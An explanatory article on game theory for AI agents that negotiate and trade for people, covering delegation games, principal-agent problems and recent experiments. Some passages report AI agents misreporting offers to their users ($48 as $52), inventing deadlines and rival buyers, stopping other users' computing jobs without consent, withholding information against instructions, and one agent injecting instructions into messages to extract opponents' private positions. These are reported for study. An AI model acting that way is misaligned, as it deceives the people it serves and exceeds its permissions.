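# Game theory and AI agents that negotiate, bid and trade for different people

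## What does it mean to treat AI agents as players in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out its foundations in 1944, and economists have since applied it to bargaining, auctions and competition between firms. Around 1990, some computer scientists began using it to study how programs with different owners should deal with one another, because they expected such programs to interact on networks. People and firms now use AI agents, systems that choose and act on someone's behalf, to buy goods, negotiate contracts and bid in auctions, and the other party may be using an agent too.

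The person or firm that an agent acts for is its *principal*. For example, the seller of a used bicycle might tell her agent to accept no less than $60, and the buyer might tell his agent to pay no more than $100. These limits are their *reservation prices*. The $40 gap between them is the *surplus*, which the two principals gain only if the bicycle is sold. At a price of $80, each gets $20 of the surplus. At $90, the seller gets $30 and the buyer gets $10.

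### The bicycle as a game

Turning the sale into a game means listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the *utility* of every outcome for each party, which is a number for how good the outcome is by that party's own preferences. Dollars of surplus can serve as utilities here if the two principals care only about money and don't mind risk. Real negotiators have endless strategies, but in this example each agent has only two. It can open modestly, with a price near the middle, or open hard, with a price near the other side's limit. The seller's gain comes first in each cell.

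| | Buyer's agent opens modestly | Buyer's agent opens hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent opens modestly** | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| **Seller's agent opens hard** | 30, 10 | 5, 5 |

When both sides open hard, each gets only 5 on average because the talks usually collapse. This assumes that they fail three times in four and otherwise end at $80.

A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the others do, and this game has none. Against a modest opponent a hard opening pays 30 and a modest one 20. Against a hard opponent the modest opening is better, by 10 to 5. A small change to the numbers would alter this. If two hard openings paid 12 each, opening hard would be best in both cases, and two agents that followed this impeccable advice would get 12 apiece when they could have had 20. (That is the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game in the subject.)

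When no player has a dominant strategy, theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, treat this as a kind of stability, since neither agent can do better while the other keeps to its strategy. Two modest openings are not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 10 by switching to a hard opening. Two hard openings are not one either, because either agent could gain 5 by switching to a modest opening. The other two cells are both equilibria. If the seller's agent opens hard and the buyer's opens modestly, the seller's agent would lose 10 by switching and the buyer's would lose 5. The same is true with the roles reversed.

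In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses its opening at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent opens modestly. A modest opening is then worth 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 10*p*, and a hard one is worth 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 25*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, where both are worth about 13.3. If each agent opens modestly with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. This equilibrium is poor, though, because both agents open hard four times in nine.

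*Welfare*, here the average of the principals' utilities, is 20 in every cell of the table except the last, where it is 5. In the equilibrium with chance it is 13.3. (Jennings and colleagues use the sum, which ranks outcomes the same way when the number of parties is fixed.) Welfare doesn't depend on how utility is divided, so a split of 30 and 10 scores the same as an even one. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from two hard openings to any other cell is a Pareto improvement. Moving from (30, 10) to (20, 20) is not, even though it makes the split equal, because the seller loses 10.

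An excellent agent can easily choose its opening once it has a belief about its opponent. It opens hard if the chance of a modest opponent is above one third, and modestly if it is below. But it needs some basis for that belief, and the other agent has the same problem. If each expects the equilibrium that favours its own principal, both open hard and both principals get 5, even though neither agent has made a mistake in its reasoning. Smarter agents would face the same difficulty, because the payoffs in the table produce two unequal equilibria and give no reason to expect one over the other.

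Something outside the table has to determine which outcome is selected. It could be a reputation, a message before the talks, a rule of the marketplace, or what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. Jeffrey Rosenschein's group at Hebrew University counts bringing focal points into AI among its contributions. In the bicycle sale, an even split at $80 stands out, at least to anyone who knows both limits.

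Each agent usually has *private information*, here its own principal's reservation price, and must guess the other's. The buyer's agent may face a seller who would take $60 or one who would walk away at $95, and an opening offer that suits the first would lose the second. The deal may fail even when the agents agree on what is fair. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's buying agent that receive different signals of what the product is worth to the buyer. Each follows a rule for sharing the surplus but applies it to its own estimate. In the bicycle example, suppose both agents know the seller's limit is $60 and have orders to insist on half the surplus. If the seller's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $120 to the buyer, it holds out for $90. If the buyer's agent estimates $100, it stops at $80. The sale fails, and by the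 buyer's agent's estimate $40 of surplus is lost.

### Whose interests?

In game theory, a shopping assistant can be self-interested even if it wants nothing for itself, because the term refers to the utilities that guide a player's choices. A loyal buyer's agent is guided by the buyer's utilities. If it talks the price down from $90 to $80, the buyer saves $10 and the seller receives $10 less. The more loyal an agent is to one side, the more selfish it therefore looks to the other. An agent that went easy on the seller out of general kindness would represent the buyer less well.

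This is a practical concern for agents built on large language models, because developers train those models to be agreeable. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests that such training may lead an agent to concede too early. The bicycle game assumes for now that the agent is perfectly loyal. A formal "delegation game" drops that assumption and gives the agent and principal separate utilities.

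Self-interest matters more the further the principals' interests diverge. Suppose the price is settled, the two agents only need to pick a place for the handover, and neither principal cares where it is. The agents then share a goal. They can still fail by sending their principals to different street corners, but neither has a reason to mislead the other, so a single message solves the problem.

At the other extreme, suppose both principals have bound themselves to the sale and only the price remains open. One side can gain a dollar only if the other loses it. Game theory is strongest in this case of pure conflict. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such two-player game with finitely many strategies, each side has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees it a certain average result whatever the opponent does. He also proved that the highest average one side can guarantee itself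 equals the lowest the other can hold it to. Good play by both sides therefore determines the average result each can expect. Chess and Go are games of pure conflict, and an AI system's record at them is weak evidence about how it would bargain over the bicycle.

Most delegated dealings, like the original sale, have mixed motives. Both principals lose if there is no deal, but they disagree about which deal to make. Supply contracts have the same structure, with more terms to settle. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller who must agree on a quantity and a total payment, where only the buyer knows how strong demand is. The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment determines how it is split. An agent will lose profit that both sides could have shared if it treats such talks as pure conflict, and will give away some of its principal's share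 if it treats them as teamwork.

### From hand-coded negotiators to language models

Research on such agents is more than thirty years old. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin asked what rules the designers of rival software assistants should agree on, knowing that each assistant would serve its own user. In one of their standard examples, two postmen can swap letters before setting out so that they walk less. If neither can see into the other's sack, a postman can gain by lying. In one case, a postman who hides a letter walks two units, while an honest one could expect to walk four. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proposed changing the rules so that the postmen bargain over lotteries for who carries the whole load, which removes the gain from hiding that letter.

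That separation between the rules of an encounter (the *protocol*) and each agent's strategy within them shaped the field. Jennings and colleagues describe a simple protocol in which both agents make a proposal in every round. If the proposals overlap, there is a deal. If not, each agent either concedes something or repeats its proposal, and the talks end when neither concedes. In a strategy for this protocol named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes just enough that the other agent then has more to lose. Two agents that use this strategy reach a Pareto-optimal deal, meaning that no other deal would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. But the two strategies are not in equilibrium, because an agent can gain by deviating at the last step.

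Jennings and colleagues also listed reasons for caution about the approach. People find it very hard to state consistent preferences, especially over several issues at once. A result proved for one set of rules may not hold if a detail changes. Computing the best strategy is often infeasible. At the time, there was also "virtually no work" on how a user could tell an agent how to negotiate.

Engineers therefore wrote strategies by hand. In 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published formulas for calculating the next offer from the time remaining and the opponent's behavior. From 2010 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition set such programs against each other. Some researchers also tested them against people. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) describes an agent built for a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It played its equilibrium strategy and never compromised,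 which frustrated its human opponents so much that the talks often ended without agreement. The strategy was a best reply to an opponent who also played the equilibrium, and the people did not. Kraus's team then let the agent accept somewhat less than its equilibrium share and ask for extra in its opening offer. The revised agent scored higher than people did, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two roles.

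Most of these programs could not handle free conversation. When Kraus's team gave one of their better negotiators a module that translated typed English into its formal language, it did badly because people settled the issues one at a time while the agent kept proposing complete packages. Language models removed that barrier. Albayaydh and Zhao recount that by 2023 and 2024, researchers were testing general-purpose models on multi-party negotiation games without giving them a hand-written strategy.

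The competitions changed accordingly. In a recent international one, Liang and Xu report, 286 people wrote instructions in ordinary language and their agents held 182,812 negotiations. Language also allows many more strategies than the designers of the 1990s had to consider, since their postmen chose from a fixed menu of proposals. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), one high-performing entry slipped instructions into its messages to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions.

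### Where agents deal now

Supplier contracts are the most developed use. Liang and Xu write that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP are among the large buyers using similar tools. PYMNTS adds Maersk and Vodafone, and notes that the agents' terms are binding. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese report of a podcast from October 2026, 鲍 quotes Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent company Lio. Keil says that large firms used to leave purchases under $50,000 unnegotiated because they lacked the staff, so even a mediocre agent is an improvement. He has a product to sell, but he also describes customers as wary. A person approves each round at first, and the agent's authority grows with experience. The supplier may still have a human negotiating with the agent.

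Agents also haggle over second-hand goods, which is about as close as practice gets to the bicycle example. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which bargains for individual sellers on the Chinese resale platform Xianyu, and Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic's employees had agents trade their personal belongings.

Consumer shopping by AI agents is more ambitious but so far tiny in volume. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders across the fraud-prevention company's merchant network over the Thanksgiving shopping days of 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. Meta's Muse, introduced that September, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29. That growth started from a very small base. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the payment processor Stripe recorded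 $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same days of 2025.

Trust and competence are both obstacles for AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether a television had to work for gaming. Jennings and colleagues raised this concern in 2001, noting that an agent needs to know a person's utilities before it can play a game well for them.

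These shopping agents mostly play a simpler game than the bicycle sale, because the store sets the price and the agent can accept it or look elsewhere. In the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills a cart and pays as a human shopper would.

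## When do the people behind the agents end up badly off?

The bicycle game assumed perfectly loyal agents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) drop that assumption in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their *delegation game*, only the agents make moves, but the agents and the people they act for, called principals, have separate utilities. The agents' utilities describe what their choices actually pursue, while the principals' utilities describe how good each outcome is for the principals.

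Principals can lose out through a failure of *control*, when an agent departs from its principal's wishes. For example, an agent may concede too early because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Principals can also lose out through a failure of *cooperation*, when agents serve their principals but still do badly together, as when a buyer's and a seller's agents both make such tough opening offers that they lose the sale.

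Each kind of failure can come from alignment (what the players prefer) or from capability (how good they are at getting it). A self-driving car might take a road its passenger dislikes because it prioritizes speed above all, or because it misjudged the traffic. Two cars might jam the same road because each prefers to have it to itself, or because they have no way to coordinate their routes.

### Two cars and two roads

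Sourbut and colleagues use such cars as their running example. Each car chooses between route A, an autobahn, and route B, which runs along a beachfront. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2, but each car loses 3 if both take A and 2 if both take B. The passengers have their own tastes. The first number in each pair is for the first car or passenger.

| Routes taken | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
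|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes A, second takes B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes B, second takes A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Route A is dominant for both cars. A car gets 3 there rather than 2 if the other car is on A, and 6 rather than 0 if the other is on B. Both cars therefore take A and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up. Sourbut and colleagues also define an *ideal* welfare, the average if every player could have its favorite outcome at once. For the cars that is 6, which they can't achieve because only one of them can have the autobahn to itself.

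The passengers average 2.5 when both cars take A. They could have had 5, which is also their ideal, because both like the same outcome best: the first by the sea and the second on the autobahn. The conflict between the cars doesn't exist between the people. If each car had its own passenger's utilities, B would never be worse than A for the first car, A would never be worse than B for the second, and those choices would give both passengers their favorite trip. (The opposite assignment is an equilibrium too, though a feeble one, since neither car would lose anything by switching.)

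Teaching the original cars to cooperate would help the passengers less than one might expect. The cars average 4 whichever way they split up, but the passengers average 3 one way and 5 the other. The passengers might get the better split by luck, but Sourbut and colleagues ask what would guarantee them a good result.

### Four measures

Comparing an agent's utilities with its principal's requires a common scale, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten or adding a constant leaves their preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value from each player's utilities and divide by the size of what remains, which can be called the *strength* of that player's preferences. In the car example, they subtract 3, the midpoint of every player's range, and take the largest remaining number as the strength. The strength is 3 for both cars and the second passenger, but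 only 1 for the first passenger, whose best and worst trips differ little.

- **Individual alignment (IA)** is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled utilities and its principal's. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability (IC)** is how close an agent comes to its best reply, on a scale from its worst reply (0) to its best (1). In symbols it is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of that range the agent misses.
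- **Collective alignment (CA)** is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled utilities and those of the group as a whole, with stronger preferences counting for more. It is 1 only if everyone wants the same thing.
- **Collective capability (CC)** is the share of the welfare lost to selfish play that the agents manage to recover.

If distance is the largest gap in any outcome, the first car's individual alignment is 1/3. Its largest gap is 4/3, in the outcome its passenger likes best. The second car's individual alignment is 5/6, and the two cars' collective alignment is 1/3. A car that takes A nine times in ten has an individual capability of 0.9, whatever the other car does. For cars that make no mistakes, collective capability is 0 at the equilibrium average of 3 and 1 at the best average of 4, so a collective capability of one half guarantees them an average of 3.5.

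Even with that guarantee, we know little about how well the passengers will do. Sourbut and colleagues calculate that if the cars choose at random and average exactly 3.5, the passengers average between 3.75 and 4.56 when the first car is the one that mostly gives way, but only about 2.8 when the second does.

Alignment describes the game and capability describes how the agents play it, so the four measures can occur in any combination. Sourbut and colleagues prefer to hold the game fixed and credit the agents with whatever welfare they reach, whether through promises, messages, norms or institutions. The alternative is to say that agents able to sign a contract or obey a traffic light are playing a different game. On that view, they remark, defecting in a true prisoner's dilemma is the only thing to do, and so trivially counts as cooperative. Holding the game fixed keeps disagreement separate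 from skill, but collective capability then measures only how well the agents cooperated, not how they did it.

### A ceiling on the loss

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average can fall below the best they could have had. In slightly simplified notation,

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(E − F) + r(1 − CC)(W − E) + R

Here n is the number of principals and Mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences. W, E and F are averages of the agents' own utilities. W is the highest they could reach, E is the lowest in any Nash equilibrium, and F is the lowest when the agents make mistakes as large as their individual capability allows. The factor r converts the agents' utilities into the principals', and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. Substituting the values for two cars that never make mistakes and never cooperate, with K = 1 and r = 2/3, gives the following.

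| Part of the formula | Where the loss comes from | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want something other than what their principals want | 2.33 |
| r(E − F) | Agents make mistakes | 0 |
| r(1 − CC)(W − E) | Agents fail to work together | 0.67 |
| R | Agents weigh the parties differently from the principals' welfare | 0.67 |

The total is 3.67 and the passengers' actual loss is 2.5, so the ceiling holds. Most of the total comes from poor control. Even a small misalignment makes a large contribution when the person has a lot at stake. The second car is well aligned, but it contributes 1 of the 2.33 in the first row because its passenger's preferences are three times as strong as the other passenger's.

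Collective alignment enters this formula only through R. It has a larger role in a companion result, which limits the gap between ideal welfare and the best possible welfare. For the cars that limit is 2, which is exactly the gap between 4 and 6. Applied to the principals, the result concerns how far their own interests conflict, and better agents cannot remove that conflict.

If every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, makes no mistakes and cooperates fully, the first three parts of the formula are zero, but R may not be. Suppose the bicycle could be sold on even terms, which give the seller and the buyer 20 each, or on uneven terms, which give the seller 30 and the buyer 5. The principals' average is 20 on the even terms and 17.5 on the uneven ones. Now suppose the seller's agent records every utility at twice the seller's value. It still ranks every outcome as the seller does,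 so it is perfectly aligned. But the agents' average is now 30 for the even terms and 32.5 for the uneven ones, so two agents that maximize their joint welfare will choose the uneven terms.

Sourbut and colleagues call the missing condition *calibration*. It is perfect when the ratio of the principal's strength of preference to the agent's is the same for every principal and agent pair. In the car example the ratios are 1/3 and 1, so the cars treat the first passenger's mild preferences as if they were as strong as the second's. Without calibration, perfect agents still guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, but not the highest welfare.

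Sourbut and colleagues accept that an AI system may have no welfare in the ordinary sense, which raises the question of what the scale of its utilities could mean. They answer that agents which settle on one Pareto-optimal outcome over another implicitly give each party some weight, and that these weights can be expressed as scales. The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rate at which one good trades for another. Calibration is therefore largely a question of who gets how much, and calling the uneven bicycle terms a loss assumes that a gain to the seller can be weighed against a gain to the buyer. This assumption is easier to accept for dollars than for a passenger's love of the sea.

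### How large the losses can be

Principals can lose almost everything even when they have perfect control of their agents. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two loyal agents get 99 each for their principals if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is dominant, so in the only equilibrium both agents defect and each principal gets 1. Each principal therefore gets 98 points less than under mutual cooperation, out of a possible 100, and other payoffs can bring the loss as close to total as one likes.

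Principals can end up badly off even when their interests nearly coincide, as the traveller's dilemma shows. An airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner's agent claims a value between $2 and $100. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the owner whose agent claimed less and deducts $2 from the other. If both agents claim $100, each owner gets $100, but an agent that drops to $99 gets its owner $101. The same reasoning applies at $99 and at every step below it, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. The owners' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they want nearly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches everything that was at stake.

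These results are about equilibrium play, but people in laboratory versions of the traveller's dilemma often keep their claims high when the bonus is small. If an agent that reasoned more strictly than people do met another like itself, it would do worse for its principal in this game than a person would.

Small mistakes can do just as much harm. Suppose each agent can choose A, B or C, and each gets 100 if both choose A. If the other agent chooses B, an agent gets 1 for choosing A, 0.95 for B and 0 for C. Answering B with B looks like a minor error, since the agent still gets 95% of what it could have had. But if both agents do it, each gets 0.95 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for any size of error above zero. An agent acting alone with the same flaw would lose only 5%, but here each agent's error reduces what the other can gain by playing well. Small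 mistakes do less harm in many other games. If every nearly rational way to play is close to an exact equilibrium, the loss from small mistakes is also small.

### Simulated games and limited data

Sourbut and colleagues tested how the measures behave away from these extremes by generating random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure in steps while holding the other three at 0.9, drew 25 games at each step, and averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes that agents of that quality might reach. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Collective alignment limited what the principals could get even when all else went well. The pattern held with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the theorem's ceiling became looser. In a separate set of 100,000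 games, poor calibration left some principals' welfare unrealized even when the agents were fully aligned and cooperative by their own standards.

These simulations mainly check the formula. The experimenters drew the utilities at random, without the reservation prices or budgets that structure a real sale, and set the measures as inputs. The simulations don't show how well any actual agent would score.

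Estimating the measures from behavior is harder. Sourbut and colleagues assumed that an observer sees a sample of outcomes along with everyone's payoffs. Alignment is then fairly easy to estimate by comparing the two sets of utilities on the sample. Capability, though, depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and capable agents rarely reveal the worse alternatives. An observer who only sees the agents together also can't tell how each would do alone.

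If all utilities are non-negative and the observer sees agents acting both alone and together, the ratio of the lowest observed welfare to the highest gives an upper limit on collective capability. A similar ratio gives an upper limit on individual capability. These limits are guaranteed only with unlimited data, and because they are upper limits, they can make poor agents look good. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate than those of capability. Even alignment would be hard to measure for a real shopping agent, because the observer would not be given the shopper's utilities.

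### Experiments that separate the failures

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by doing some of an agent's work themselves. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same model in a game where each needed information from the others to complete its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the instructions told all of them to maximize the group's revenue. The study tested eight models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect play would, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

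Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15%. Giving agents a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit step-by-step instructions helped models that only lacked competence.

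The separation is imperfect. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but only 17% when the system did the asking, so automating the requests seems to have changed the model's behavior as well as isolating it. The instructions also gave all ten agents the same goal, so a model that withheld information was disobeying its instructions. In a delegation game, that is at least partly a failure of control.

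*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements, one in which each user has a separate agent and one in which a single coordinator serves everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew, many agents never acted.

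Much of this had little to do with selfishness. In another environment, one member of a group made a request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in many runs it checked out before the message reached its context. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. The agents had enough common ground for a good outcome but lacked a reliable procedure for reaching it, which is a mundane case of low collective capability.

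In the computing environment, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so average welfare hid the problem. Users whose jobs were stopped would probably feel badly represented.

The coordinator is a useful benchmark, but rivals could seldom use one, since a buyer and a seller are unlikely to tell the same agent their limits. Users who share an employer or a clinic can choose between a coordinator and separate agents, and these results are a reason not to choose separate agents by default. A middle option is to keep the separate agents and add one to direct them. When Paliskara and colleagues did this with teams of four or eight Claude agents, and told the directing agent to rank jobs by value, the teams did better than the coordinator.

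A model's skill at pursuing its own goals also seems to be a poor guide to how much it cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models showed similar strategic competence, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. This fits the decision to measure individual and collective capability separately.

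None of these experiments shows perfectly aligned agents producing a bad result together. Neither does *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that groups of agents working for one business met its goals better than a single agent but followed ethical rules less well. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The claim that perfect control is not enough rests on the proofs rather than on experiments. The experiments indicate how often ordinary agents fail and in what ways.

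### Principals who act, and people outside the game

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has one agent and delegates everything to it, and that the agents choose simultaneously in a single round. They name the first two assumptions as ones to relax. They also leave out principals who choose their agents' goals with their rivals in mind.

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), each principal's only move is to choose how to describe its wishes to its agent. If the other agents' behavior is fixed, the most a principal can gain by misdescribing its wishes is exactly the difference between the result of an honest description and the best result that any description could produce. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when it already leads the agent to the best action that any description could produce. Suppose a cautious bidding agent offers 40% of the value its principal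 reports, when the best bid is 50% of the true value. The principal should then overstate the value by 25%. In a delegation game where principals tell their agents nothing, this agent would count as a control failure, but here a principal who understands the flaw can correct for it.

People can also keep the final decision for themselves. *Choose Your Agent (2026)* studied group bargaining in which participants could use an AI system as an advisor, a coach or a delegate. Handing control to the delegate brought the greatest short-term economic gains, but groups missed these gains because participants wanted to decide for themselves. Participants who received advice often ignored it or edited the proposals toward cautious, evenly balanced trades. The study suggests that such trades build trust that brings benefits later, which a single-round game cannot measure.

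All these results measure welfare only for the principals in the game. If two sellers' agents learn to cooperate perfectly and raise their prices together, both sellers gain, and this counts as an improvement under the theorem. The formula leaves out the customers who pay those prices unless they are also counted as principals.

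## How well does an agent know and serve the person it represents?

In a delegation game, individual alignment measures how far an agent's utilities differ from its principal's, but it doesn't explain the difference. Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied why such differences arise between people, which they call the *principal–agent problem*. One person hires another, the two want somewhat different things, and the employer can't see everything the other knows or does.

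Economists distinguish hidden information from hidden action. A job applicant who knows she is bad at the job has hidden information, so the employer may hire the wrong person. This problem is called *adverse selection*. An employee who slacks off when nobody is watching takes a hidden action, and this problem is called *moral hazard*.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether a miner works hard, only whether the find is worth $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from the extra effort and shirks, so the owner can expect $1,000 before wages. If the owner instead pays $100 for a large find and nothing otherwise, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about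 $33. If that makes the effort worthwhile, the miner works hard and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

The bonus works because the miner wants money, but a language-model agent has no use for $100. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps give an agent a financial interest of its own, but that would create the same conflict that employers try to manage in people. Kolt adds that pay often addresses the wrong problem, because human agents tend to cause harm when they lack the motivation to serve their principals, while software often lacks the competence.

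An unpaid agent can still fail its principal. It may not know what the principal wants, or it may know and do something else. It may also serve another party, such as its provider or an advertiser. These problems need different remedies, because an agent that asks more questions will learn more about what its principal wants but will be just as likely to favor an advertiser.

### Five minutes about books

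Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to *Project Deal*, measured how much agents knew about the people they served. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away. Each chatted briefly with Claude, Anthropic's model, about reading, then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor to negotiate deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

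The participants also ranked ten books, so the experimenters could check how well each agent represented its person. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, on average. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be fair, though random guesses would match on about 50%. At 61%, an agent offered a swap between two of the ten books, picked at random, would misjudge its person's preference about two times in five. These mistakes matter less when the person likes the two books almost equally.

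The agents traded well, but Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Skillful haggling can't do much for a person whose agent is trying to get the wrong book.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But an experiment with used cars suggests that a firm should still worry about the wording of its instructions, even if it buys the best model.

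### The same car, different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) removed the uncertainty about preferences by giving every participant the same goal. Each wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent selling a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent buying it. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus from a deal was $4,000. Participants' bonuses depended only on how much of the surplus their agents won, averaged over the two roles. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their playbooks.

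Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, even though everyone had identical goals and used the same technology. Participants' characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. Gender and personality both predicted outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63% of the variation. These figures are associations, and the experimenters couldn't assign people their personalities, but the written instructions are the obvious route by which such differences could reach the agents.

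Imas and colleagues treat a person's instructions to an agent as a contract which, like most contracts, is incomplete, because nobody can write an instruction for every contingency. The agent fills the gaps by a process that the person can't inspect, which they call "specification hazard". They call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective "machine fluency". A person who lacks it may get a poor price even from an agent that follows instructions faithfully, and they suggest that machine fluency could become a new source of inequality.

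They also found that better models made little difference. This seems to contradict Project Swap, but the two results may be compatible, because how much a factor appears to matter depends partly on how much the experimenters let it vary. The Camry instructions came from many people of unequal skill, while Anthropic chose the instructions for its re-runs. Liang and Xu describe these sources of variation as layers (the principal, the prompt and the provider), and their study compares providers under a common prompt.

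### Agents that know and do otherwise

If missing information is the problem, the user could stay involved and answer questions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with seven games and eight models. In one condition, the agent had a written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, it had no description but could consult the user privately, and the user had to approve the final deal. Another language model played the user.

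Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in the opening consultation, and there was no gain when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents without a user already had a description of the same preferences, so additional facts about them can't explain the gain. Agents with a user opened with more aggressive offers on average, which suggests that the conversations made them firmer. There was no significant gain in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and had to discover which trades would suit both.

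When users were involved, agents also misled or pressured them in 14.3% of games. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52. Another said it would finalize the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Misconduct toward the other party, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled. None of this was related to payouts, so it doesn't look like hard bargaining.

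A language model identified the misconduct from transcripts, so the exact rates depend on its judgment. The 14.3% also has no proper baseline, because an agent without a user has nobody on its own side to mislead. Still, these agents could see the true offer and reported a different one. A longer interview about the user's preferences wouldn't fix this failure of conduct.

Training agents to be agreeable may cause problems besides early concessions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes models that also disclose information too soon and prefer an agreement even when it is bad for the principal. The usual scores can hide these failures. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that most tests of negotiating agents report how often they reach agreement and how much surplus they win, but that an agent that closes every deal can still violate every duty the law would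 impose on it.

### Whose agent is it?

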